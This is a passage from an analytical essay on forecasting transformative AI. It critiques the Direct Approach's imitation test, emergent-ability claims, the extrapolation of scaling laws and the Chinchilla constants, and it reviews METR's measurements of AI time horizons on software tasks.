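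The staff's estimates matter even more. With the published constants, moving from the 15th to the 85th percentile of the slowdown changes the requirement by more than nine orders of magnitude, and the same move for the length changes it by nearly eleven. Barnett had criticized Cotra's distribution for being too broad to be informative, and his own has much the same problem. He replies that experiments could narrow it. He and Besiroglu proposed one in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90 per cent sure whether a person or a model wrote it. Comparing their speed with the ideal judge's would give the slowdown directly.

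### Objections to the imitation test

A slow judge makes the test easier to pass. A text that an ideal judge can't distinguish from an expert's has no defect that matters, but one that only gets past a judge who misses 98 per cent of the evidence may have defects which that judge missed. A well-written paper with invented data could pass. In his post introducing the method, *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett assumed that the judges would have established that the papers were good and not fraudulent, so the model had presumably carried out the steps of real research. But judges who can establish that are much closer to ideal, so the slowdown should be lower and the compute requirement higher. When Convergence Analysis assumed judges only two to five times slower than ideal, the model's median date became more than forty years later.

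Nuño Sempere objected in his *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* that judges who knew they were updating too slowly could correct for it. He suspected that they also make outright errors and sometimes take evidence for one side as evidence for the other. Barnett and Besiroglu themselves expected their volunteers to improve with practice. If practice cut the slowdown from 50 to 10, the model would need a reducible loss five times lower, which would take about 35,000 times the compute at the published exponents.

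Sempere also worried that a model might be perfect apart from an occasional giveaway, like the malformed hands in AI-generated pictures. Average loss barely reflects such errors. Suppose a model writes exactly like an expert, except that one token in a thousand is a blunder no expert would make. The blunders add only about 0.001 nats to its loss. According to the formula, a judge with a slowdown of 50 would need about 88,000 tokens to detect this model, but any reader who recognizes the blunder will detect it after about 1,000. A 10,000-token paper would contain about ten blunders, and one may be enough to ruin a proof.

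The formula fails here because the loss measures how well the model predicts *human* text, whereas the judge is reading text that the model wrote. The evidence in that text depends on the reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), which can be far larger and cannot be calculated from the scaling law. The example does not refute the principle, since the judge can in fact tell the model from an expert. It shows that a low average loss is not enough to establish that the judge cannot tell them apart.

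Another objection, from a commenter on Barnett's post, is that E is only the loss that one kind of network approaches on one body of data, and need not equal the entropy of language. Barnett replied that the two should be equal if the network could in principle represent a wide enough range of patterns. He conceded that real models probably fall short, partly because they can read only a limited stretch of text at once. If E were even 0.01 nats above the true entropy, no amount of scaling would bring the divergence down to the 0.0088 nats in the example. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 nats for E, and their estimate differs from the published one by 0.12 nats, so nobody can tell from the loss whether a model's divergence is low enough.

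The derivation also assumes that language is stationary, meaning that its statistical patterns stay the same throughout, and ergodic, meaning that one long sample is representative of the whole. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that neither is strictly true, because a word may depend on something arbitrarily far back. Sempere wondered whether a text reporting a new discovery could fit these assumptions. Another commenter pointed out that people write in response to events that are not in the text, and thought that ignoring this biased the forecast towards early dates. Averaging over tokens also gives a routine phrase the same weight as the step on which an argument depends.

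Barnett accepted most of these criticisms but did not think any of them devastating. He was trying to improve on biological anchors and thought he probably had. The commenter who had questioned E also doubted that a model trained on existing papers could write an original one. Barnett replied that GPT-3.5 already wrote original poems, so models seemed to learn both to copy writers and to do what writers do. The same commenter noted that people are probably worse at predicting tokens than any GPT model, and asked why a low loss should indicate human-level reasoning. Barnett answered that his threshold depends on whether people can tell long texts apart and has almost nothing to do with how well they predict text.

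Barnett's main defence is that a model can be competent without being indistinguishable from a person. It might do excellent research in a style that nobody would mistake for a person's, and developers may find a route that needs less compute than imitation. This is a good answer to critics who think the requirement is too high, but a weaker one to the objections about judges, blunders and entropy, which imply that imitation itself would take more compute than the formula gives. If those objections are right, competence could still come earlier, but the calculated figure would no longer be a dependable bound. Barnett wrote that the method would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI. He also granted that loss might be a poor guide to ability, and that forecasters might need test results instead.

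### The dispute over emergent abilities

Loss could also be a poor guide to what models can do long before they imitate experts. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when the score suddenly rose. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with around 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better.

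A flat curve can be misleading, as results on the Word in Context test show. In this test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance, and GPT-3's developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and was trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, later scored well above chance.

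Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps in ability came from how researchers scored the tests. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability r, and the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, the score is r^5. As r rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent, which looks like a sudden breakthrough. Quanta Magazine reported that when the researchers gave credit for partly correct answers, ability at addition improved gradually with model size.

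Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this explanation. For six of their emergent tasks, they measured the loss on the correct answers and found that it fell even while the scores stayed near chance. But they also saw jumps on multiple-choice tests, which don't require getting a long answer entirely right, and they could not predict from the falling loss at what scale a jump would come.

Later experiments showed that scoring explains only some of the jumps. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), scored MMLU and a similar Chinese exam by the probability a model gave to the correct answer, which can rise by any small amount. Performance was still flat until the training loss fell below a certain value, and then it improved. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that training runs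 differing only in their random starting point can split into two groups, one that acquires an ability and one that does not. The average over many runs then appears to improve gradually, even though no single run does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) cites several studies that found sharp transitions within single training runs, both in continuous scores and in the models' internal workings.

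The result of Du and colleagues partly helps forecasters. If abilities appear at particular values of the loss, then loss is still the right scale for measuring progress, but nobody knows the value for an ability that no model has yet shown. The Direct Approach avoids this problem by setting its threshold at the point where a model matches human experts in everything they write. A model at that point must already have whatever abilities such writing requires, however suddenly they appeared. Forecasters who extrapolate test scores can't avoid the problem this way, because a test on which today's models score at chance gives no trend to extend.

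### Predicting test scores from loss or compute

Since 2024 researchers have tested more directly whether they can predict a model's scores before training it. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported a regular relationship between loss and performance. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of the tasks (39 per cent). On the others, it got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated or showed no trend.

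They also found that a comparison between training corpora could reverse depending on which text they used to measure loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one corpus seemed better than another when they measured loss on web text, but worse when they used computer code. But some of the irregularity came from the experiments. BoolQ, a reading test, showed no trend in one set of models because their losses were too close together, and a clearer trend in another set with a wider range. Many of the models were also tiny by current standards. Those in one of the two collections had between 20 million and one billion parameters.

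Loss is a better guide to ability when the training data stay the same. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of small-scale training studies, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same abilities, even if they differ in size, design or the way they divide text into tokens. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that results for models of several sizes, trained with different ways of stretching a limited supply of data, all fell on one curve when plotted against loss. But the small models scored almost nothing on school mathematics and programming, so for those tests the study measured how well the models predicted the text of the correct answer. The curve for those tests therefore relates one kind of prediction to another and does not show when a model will start solving the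 problems.

Better text prediction does not always mean greater ability when conditions vary. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites models with identical loss but substantially different abilities, and translation systems whose loss kept improving while their translations got worse. Forecasters looking decades ahead cannot assume that the data will stay fixed, because developers will change it many times.

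One alternative is to leave out the loss and predict scores from compute. At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, carried out 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens. For twelve common tests they fitted the formula

−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero, and A and α are constants for each test. They fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The predictions were off by two percentage points on average. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Predicting the loss first and then the score from the loss gave about three times the error, because mistakes in the first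 step carried over into the second. The Direct Approach also goes through loss, although its second step uses a theoretical judge instead of a curve fitted to test scores.

Krajewski and colleagues included only runs that scored at least five points above chance in their fit, so their method cannot predict when a model will first succeed at a task. Models they trained on web text alone stayed at chance on mathematics and code. Their largest runs used about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a seventh of the total used to train GPT-3.

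*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network to forecast a model's accuracy from its past scores and its losses on individual tokens, rather than from its average loss. The mean error over 66 tasks was 1.99 per cent, compared with 3.56 per cent for a standard curve based on average loss. This supports the complaint that averaging loses useful information, though the improvement is in forecasting scores on existing tests.

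Researchers have checked such forecasts over much smaller increases in compute than the Direct Approach needs. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* predicts accuracy late in a training run from checkpoints that had used about an eighteenth of the compute. In 2023, according to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average success on a set of programming problems from models with a thousandth of the compute, although performance on individual problems did not always improve with scale. The worked example above extends the curve by a factor of more than a billion.

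Developers also train models further after they have learned to predict text, for example by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that the scores models can attain after this further training follow an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of the initial training compute, levelling off at the top. The average loss from the first stage may be a better guide to what a model can do occasionally than to what it does reliably. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), it was a better predictor of whether at least one of many attempts at a problem would succeed than of whether at least one of a few would. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts is of little use for work that nobody can easily check. Reinforcement learning can build on those rare successes,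 but this takes compute that the original scaling law does not include. In that study's small models, the best share of total compute to spend on reinforcement learning rose with size, from about 20 per cent at 50 million parameters to 28 per cent at 680 million.

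## Can a scaling law be extended over many orders of magnitude?

In the Direct Approach, a forecaster fits a curve to small training runs and extrapolates it to a scale nobody has reached. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of up to about 16 billion parameters on at most 500 billion tokens, so no run in their fit can have used much more than 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The worked example above extends their curve to 10^33 FLOP, which is more than ten billion times as much compute. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that their estimate assumes the laws hold "over many more orders of magnitude of compute". Critics doubt that anyone can know this. Even if the curve keeps its shape, a small error in the fit becomes large when the curve is extended that far.

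### How a small error grows

In the worked example, reducible loss falls as C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β), or 0.154 with the published constants. Dividing the reducible loss by r then takes

log10(r) / γ

orders of magnitude more compute. For the 28-fold reduction in the example, the distance beyond Chinchilla is 1.447 / 0.154, or 9.4 orders of magnitude. If γ is 10 per cent smaller, the distance is 10.4 and the compute requirement is eleven times higher (less than two years' delay at 3.6-fold annual growth). If γ is 10 per cent larger, the requirement falls to about a seventh. Over a distance of only two orders of magnitude, the smaller γ would raise the compute needed by a factor of just 1.7.

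Errors in the measured losses grow in the same way. *Small-Scale Experiments* derives how far an error in one run shifts the extrapolated loss. The shift increases with the length of the extrapolation and with that run's distance from the middle of the fitted range. Suppose researchers know the floor, E, and fit a line to five runs spread evenly over two orders of magnitude. If they extrapolate nine orders further, a 1 per cent error in the largest run's reducible loss shifts the prediction by about 4 per cent, which changes the compute requirement by about 30 per cent.

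Nobody knows the floor, and *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that errors in estimating it are tied to errors in the slope. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives a γ of 0.178 and a distance of 7.0 orders of magnitude beyond Chinchilla, with a standard error for E of 0.03 nats. If the true floor is 0.03 nats lower, and the curve still passes through Chinchilla's loss at the same steepness, more of the loss is reducible, but that part shrinks by a smaller proportion as compute grows, so γ is only 0.150. The distance becomes 8.9 orders, which means about 70 times more compute. A floor 0.03 nats higher would mean about 60 times less. Yet between a hundredth of Chinchilla's compute and Chinchilla itself, the original curve and the one with the lower floor differ by at most 0.014 nats, under 1 per cent of the loss.

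### The dispute over the Chinchilla constants

The refit lowered the compute requirement about 200-fold. The larger γ accounts for a factor of about 20, and the higher floor accounts for most of the rest because it means less of Chinchilla's loss is reducible.

Besiroglu and colleagues also challenged the precision that Hoffmann and colleagues had claimed. The best model size grows as C^a, where a = β/(α+β), and the original paper put a between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but the original paper probably used fewer than 500. Their own 80 per cent interval was about 50 times wider.

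The same fault that had spoiled the constants also made the interval too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues measured the uncertainty by repeating the fit on random resamples of their data, but the program stopped so early each time that the values barely moved from where they started. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) checked this again from the published chart and got an interval about 0.045 wide. It also reproduced the narrow interval by starting every resampled fit from the already fitted values.

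The main practical advice still holds. Both reanalyses put *a* near 0.5, so model size and data should still grow in about equal proportion. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20, which matches the refit. The faulty constants would have made little difference to a developer who followed the headline advice, but they gave a forecaster who applied the formula at 10^33 FLOP a requirement about 200 times too high, which made transformative AI look further away.

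Some ambiguity remains even after the fitting program is corrected. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and fitted Hoffmann's formula in the usual way. They then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. At 300 times the largest run's compute, the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed for the same loss. Some of that spread arose because the standard procedure had missed the best possible fit by 2 to 180 per cent. But on artificial data, two curves within 1 per cent of the best fit still differed by a factor of 75. The Direct Approach extrapolates much further than 300-fold, so its spread should be wider.

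### Formulas that let the slope change

The formula itself may also be wrong. A simple power law cannot describe tasks such as arithmetic on long numbers, where progress speeds up and later slows down. To describe such tasks, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proposed a formula that can bend in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*. On a graph with logarithmic axes, it consists of nearly straight segments joined by smooth curves.

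So far, the bending formula's extra freedom has not made forecasts of language models more accurate. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) held out the tenth of the runs that used the most compute in several published collections and predicted their losses from the rest. On the Chinchilla data, the bending formula missed by about 7 per cent and Hoffmann's by about 2. They gave the bending formula a single combined measure of scale, as is usual, which may have put it at a disadvantage. For test scores, Krajewski and colleagues found that the bending formula did slightly worse than a simple power law. Researchers can detect a bend that has already begun, because the errors of the fit then show a trend, but they cannot fit a bend that lies entirely beyond the data.

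Other researchers have kept the power law but changed how parameters and data combine. In Hoffmann's formula, doubling the data reduces the loss by the same amount whatever the model's size. In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained about 1,000 models and found that this reduction depends on model size, so they let the data exponent vary with size. Their formula predicted the loss of a 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.47 per cent. Its average error was 0.50 per cent across all their test runs beyond the fitted range, compared with 2.68 per cent for Hoffmann's formula.

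At Meta, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, added a single exponent:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k = 1, the new formula is the same as Hoffmann's. On three held-out runs of about 10^22 FLOP, Hoffmann's formula had an average error of 5.2 per cent and the new one 0.7 per cent. When the researchers refitted Li and colleagues' formula using their own procedure, it missed seven larger runs from Li's project by 2.4 per cent on average, so a formula's accuracy depends partly on who fits it.

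Hoffmann's formula is least accurate for models that are very large or very small relative to their data. Compute-based forecasts assume a good balance between model size and data, so these errors are less serious for forecasters than they look. However, the new exponent also multiplies γ, so two formulas can agree on the available runs and still predict that loss will fall at different rates over the next nine orders of magnitude.

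### How well do predictions of larger runs do?

In one of the most impressive tests, researchers at Marin, an open research project, trained a series of models called Delphi with between 3 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and registered a forecast of the final loss for a 10^23 FLOP run before carrying it out. According to the page for one of the models, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the forecast came within 0.2 per cent of the actual loss.

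The result depended on how Marin designed and fitted the series. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several methods on the seven Delphi runs of 10^21 FLOP or more. Marin's forecast had an average error of 0.018 nats, while Hoffmann's formula, fitted to the same small runs, missed by 0.149 nats. The latter error is nearly as large as Chinchilla's entire reducible loss under the refitted constants.

A later Marin run was harder to predict. *Meta Models* compares forecasts with 14 measurements taken during training. Marin's own scaling law was off by an average of 0.058 nats, while a method that also used the run's first few measurements was off by 0.022. The run crashed about 15 per cent of the way through, so neither forecast of its final loss could be checked.

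Outside language modelling, *Predict before you train* (2026) reports five models trained on particle-physics data with up to 113 times the compute of the largest run used to fit the scaling law. All five had losses within 0.7 per cent of the predicted values. The table compares these extrapolations with those in the worked example.

| Prediction | Largest run in the fit | Distance beyond it | Error in loss |
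|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 25-billion-parameter model | 4 × 10^21 FLOP | over 10 times | 0.47% |
| Videau and colleagues, Hoffmann's formula | 10^21 FLOP | about 10 times | 5.2% |
| Videau and colleagues, new formula | 10^21 FLOP | about 10 times | 0.7% |
| *Predict before you train* | 3 × 10^18 FLOP | 113 times | up to 0.7% |
| Marin, largest Delphi run | 3 × 10^20 FLOP | 333 times | 0.2% |
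| Direct Approach, refitted constants | about 5 × 10^22 FLOP at most | over 10^8 times | untested |
| Direct Approach, published constants | about 5 × 10^22 FLOP at most | over 10^10 times | untested |

Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted its final loss from models that had used up to 10,000 times less compute, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). That is an extrapolation of up to about four orders of magnitude, whereas the Direct Approach needs one of at least eight.

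Small percentage errors in loss can also hide large errors in compute, because they are percentages of the total loss, most of which no model can remove. With the refitted constants, an error of 0.2 per cent at Chinchilla's scale corresponds to about 15 per cent more or less compute. At the Direct Approach's threshold, only 0.0088 nats of reducible loss would remain. If the loss there were 0.2 per cent higher than predicted, the excess would be nearly half that amount, and removing it would take about seven times more compute. An error of 2.5 per cent would be five times the remaining reducible loss. Predictions accurate enough to plan the next training run may therefore be useless for estimating how much compute is needed to reach this threshold.

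### Ord's scaling paradox

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord accepted the scaling laws but found them discouraging, calling them evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". In the best-known graph from Kaplan and colleagues, halving the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times more compute. The exponent is 0.050, so if accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, compute has to grow as the twentieth power of accuracy. Computer scientists would rarely consider a problem tractable if the resources it required rose that steeply. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed at every level of accuracy, but Ord thinks they have not changed how steeply it rises as accuracy improves.

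Ord's measure understates the returns because it counts the irreducible loss as inaccuracy. Halving only the *reducible* loss takes about 90 times as much compute with the published constants and about 50 times as much with the refitted ones. Ord notes that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. On Hoffmann's curve, each of those steps would roughly halve the reducible loss, and people noticed a clear improvement each time. The 28-fold reduction in the worked example is almost five halvings.

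The forecast therefore already includes the diminishing returns, which are why it requires so much compute. Ord's argument is about whether developers will keep paying for it. He suggested they might, because practical value could rise much faster than the usual measures of quality. If each generation of models earns enough to fund the next, developers can continue until they run short of something money cannot quickly buy, such as electricity, chips or training data. He also noted that AI might become good enough to improve itself before then.

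Small-scale experiments offer some evidence that a modest improvement in loss can be more useful than it appears. In the chess experiments of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, models with a lower loss after initial training did better after reinforcement learning, and models that had seen more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute. A one-billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern in mathematics. These experiments did not measure revenue, but they suggest that loss and usefulness need not improve at the same rate.

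Ord also concluded that far more efficient ways of learning must exist, because people become generally intelligent without reading an entire internet of text. This favours earlier dates, since a developer who found such a method could use it in data centres built for less efficient ones.

### The forecasters' replies

Barnett and Besiroglu argue that scaling laws have already held across many orders of magnitude, for text and other kinds of data. This is good evidence that loss will keep falling smoothly for the next few orders of magnitude, but weaker evidence for any particular set of constants. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues replaced the formula that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, and in 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the new one. Each version gives different results at the scales that matter to forecasters. Fitting a curve to many orders of magnitude in hindsight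 is also much easier than predicting them.

Another reply is that the forecast is conditional on the scaling laws continuing to hold. Sempere accepted this in his review, although he thought most of the uncertainty lay in whether they would. He also noted how many constants the formula has, and recalled the joke about fitting an elephant with four parameters. A conditional forecast is legitimate, but anyone who plans around its date has to allow for the chance that the condition fails. The condition is also stricter than it sounds, because Barnett and Besiroglu's calculation assumes both that loss will keep falling as a power law and that Hoffmann's exact formula and constants are right.

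They acknowledged this, but considered it a smaller problem than deciding how long a text the model must sustain. That has been true of the errors found so far. Correcting the constants changed the requirement by a little over two orders of magnitude, whereas the range of their colleagues' estimates for the text length changes it by nearly eleven.

Forecasters can also point out that the remaining distance has shrunk. The largest training run was about 10^25 FLOP when Barnett and Besiroglu wrote, and Grok-3 passed 10^26 in 2025. The worked example needs about seven more orders of magnitude than that with the published constants, and fewer than five with the refitted ones. Correcting the constants has therefore shortened the distance more than the growth in training runs has. But the error in an extrapolation depends on its distance from the runs used to fit the curve. A company that has measured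 the loss of its own largest models can refit the curve to include them, so this reply fully applies to its forecasts. Outsiders who rely on the public tests above have to extrapolate from completed runs of at most 10^23 FLOP.

Bryant and Liu add that the constants apply to a single model design, dataset and training method, all of which developers will change many times before they reach 10^30 FLOP. This objection is weaker if the forecast is an upper bound, because developers could return to the old methods if new ones disappointed, provided they still had enough text. The bound fails only if the old curve stops falling as expected.

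### What kind of break would matter?

A one-off setback would make little difference. If reducible loss rose 5 per cent above the refitted curve and then fell at the old rate, developers would need only about 30 per cent more compute to reach the threshold.

A lasting change in slope is far more serious, especially if it comes early. If γ halves after four of the seven orders of magnitude between Chinchilla and the threshold, the remaining three orders become six, and the compute requirement rises a thousandfold. If γ halves after only one order, the requirement rises a millionfold. If γ instead doubled after four orders, the requirement would fall by a factor of only about 30. If the curve levelled off above the threshold, no amount of compute would be enough to pass the imitation test, though a model might still become transformative without passing it.

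A bend in the scaling law would affect the forecast only if it came before the threshold. Such a bend would first appear as a series of large runs whose losses all exceeded the prediction, by amounts that grew with scale. A single disappointing model would be much weaker evidence, because poor data or training settings can also raise the loss.

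## Does skill on training data carry over to real work?

A scaling law predicts how well a model will handle more text like the text it trained on. Transformative AI would also have to do other things, such as design an experiment or run a project for months. Researchers call the difference between a model's training material and its later tasks a distribution shift, and it can make a good score worthless. Lukas (2026), in *Epistemic Compression*, gives the example of the hundreds of AI tools built to detect COVID-19. Models learned shortcuts from the images, such as a hospital's tag or the word "portable" on an X-ray, instead of signs of the disease. Lukas concludes that scaling laws describe interpolation within a fixed body of data and don't describe extrapolation to shifted data.

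Lukas's own tests come from medicine and finance. A neural network that predicted deaths in intensive care scored 0.954 on its training records, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but only 0.760 on records from a later period. A simple formula using measurements that experts chose scored between 0.716 and 0.739 throughout. Lukas prefers the formula because its score hardly changed, but the network's worst result, 0.740, was still slightly above the formula's best. The test shows that training scores can greatly overstate performance in use, but not that larger models do worse on new data. Lukas's wider comparison of 15 fields also leaves out language modelling, where he accepts that complex models win.

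### Papers, discoveries and experiments

Readers of *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, the post in which Barnett introduced the Direct Approach, raised the objection in three forms.

One objection is that web text is not scientific work. A commenter asked why the loss on random internet text should equal the loss on scientific papers. Another pointed out that developers had probably already used all the papers they could get, so any additional data would have little to do with science. The average loss could then keep falling while scientific ability did not improve. For example, if papers make up 1 per cent of the text, and the loss on everything else falls by 0.1 nats while the loss on papers does not change, the average still falls by 0.099 nats. A forecaster who looks only at the average would see almost the same progress as if the loss on papers had also fallen by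 0.1 nats.

Barnett conceded most of this. He wrote that Hoffmann and colleagues had derived their law from internet data, which might be a poor guide to how hard it is to learn scientific reasoning. He wanted data on how loss scales when models train on scientific tasks, but had none.

A second form of the objection is that a model that has learned to write typical papers might only restate what is known, whereas an important new paper goes beyond all the earlier ones. Barnett cited original poems in reply, but these are much easier to produce than a new law of physics. One commenter proposed the harder test of giving a model only the information available to Newton before he found his laws of motion and seeing whether it reached equivalent insights. Another said that the equations describing reality tend to be short even though it takes a lot of thinking to find them. If so, the length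 of a finished paper understates how long a model has to reason coherently.

The remaining version of this objection is that research requires acting on the world. Scientists spend money on equipment because they cannot test their ideas by reading. The commenter who raised this wondered whether some of the "irreducible" loss might be reducible for a model that could observe the world. The commenter granted that existing text might allow confident predictions of some experimental results, but was unsure whether the scaling laws would hold for a model that was doing science.

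Barnett agreed here too. He said he was mainly trying to predict when language models would reason reliably over long texts, and that science takes a lot more than thinking well. His post had assumed that transformative AI would follow once such models existed, but he had not defended this assumption and found it questionable himself. This is a large concession, because it means the Direct Approach estimates when capable reasoners will arrive but not how long the economic transformation would take after that. Barnett hoped to fill the gap by combining his method with Davidson's takeoff model.

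### Training on tasks with checkable results

Since then, developers have added reinforcement learning to training, using tasks whose results a program can check. The model makes many attempts at a problem, such as fixing a bug in software. A program runs the software's tests on each attempt, and training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps of the successful attempts more likely.

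This partly answers all three forms of the objection. The training tasks can resemble the work that developers want done, so web text is no longer the only material. The reward depends on whether a solution works, so the model can learn methods that no person has written down. The model also acts and gets feedback on the results, at least inside a computer. A commenter on Barnett's post had predicted this outcome, expecting the fastest progress in fields where developers could cheaply let models take actions during training, and he named code and mathematics.

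Checkable results also help after training. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes experiments from early 2026 in which the AI first writes a set of tests for a large software project, then spends a very long time using them to check and improve its work. A wrong decision does little lasting damage, because a failed test exposes it and the AI tries again. With an hour or two of initial guidance from a person, AI systems completed what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on each of two software projects, though the code was of low quality.

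The same system made much less progress on a hard problem in AI research, between a few days' and a little over a week's worth, even though that problem was also easy to check. It was poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and it spent most of its time on small adjustments. Reinforcement learning is also difficult to apply where success is hard to define or slow to confirm, such as when a scientist chooses a new research direction.

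This reply creates a problem for compute-based forecasts. The Direct Approach calculates the compute requirement only from a model's loss on text, and that loss predicts the model's abilities less well the more they come from practice on tasks. Forecasters who accept the reply therefore need another way to measure progress, and many now use performance on tasks that resemble work.

### METR's time horizon

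Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) measured time horizons for METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They combined two existing collections of software and research tasks with 66 new, shorter ones. They timed people with relevant expertise on the tasks and recorded whether each model succeeded, regardless of how long the model took.

According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran each model about eight times on each task. It then fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

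P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b is 1 and the horizon is 40 hours, the model succeeds on half of 40-hour tasks, 80 per cent of 10-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 160-hour tasks. A horizon of 40 hours therefore does not mean that anyone can give the model a week's work and rely on getting it back finished. METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon, which is several times shorter.

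The first results showed the time horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019. Growth has been faster since 2024. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* estimates it at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' compute. While that share was small, developers could multiply it without increasing their total spending much.

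METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, have reached a time horizon of about one working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. So the predicted slowdown had not arrived by then. The earlier values in the table come from Wijk and colleagues and from two later articles, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

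| Model | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds |
| o3 (2025) | about 110 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | about a working week |

Going from two seconds to 40 hours takes about 16 doublings, which models achieved in under eight years.

### How solid are the measurements?

The weakest part of the method is its figures for how long tasks take people, especially the longest tasks. METR (2026) reported in January that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. The November update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer.

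In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in the human task times matter. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded at a task and treats the result as exact. When ErnestScribbler also counted failed attempts, models' time horizons rose by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

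At tenfold growth a year, a factor of 2.3 moves the forecast date by only about four months, whereas an error in the doubling time would have a larger effect the further ahead the forecast looks. ErnestScribbler could not rule out an error of the second kind, because METR may have timed stronger people on the harder tasks. If it did, those tasks would take an average expert longer than METR's figures imply, and the true horizon has grown faster than the measured one.

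Another difficulty is that the same proportional increase in the time a task takes people may not always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. Tasks that took people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the AI systems as tasks that took 30. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in time horizons before 2025 came from crossing the easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. All the growth since o3 lies beyond it, so that stretch cannot explain why the latest doublings have been so fast.

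The suite also covers a narrow range of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) noted that all the suite's tasks involved software engineering or research, and that AI ability varies greatly between types of task. The paper looked at other fields, including self-driving cars and general computer use, but the data for many of them were less reliable.

### From time horizon to a compute requirement

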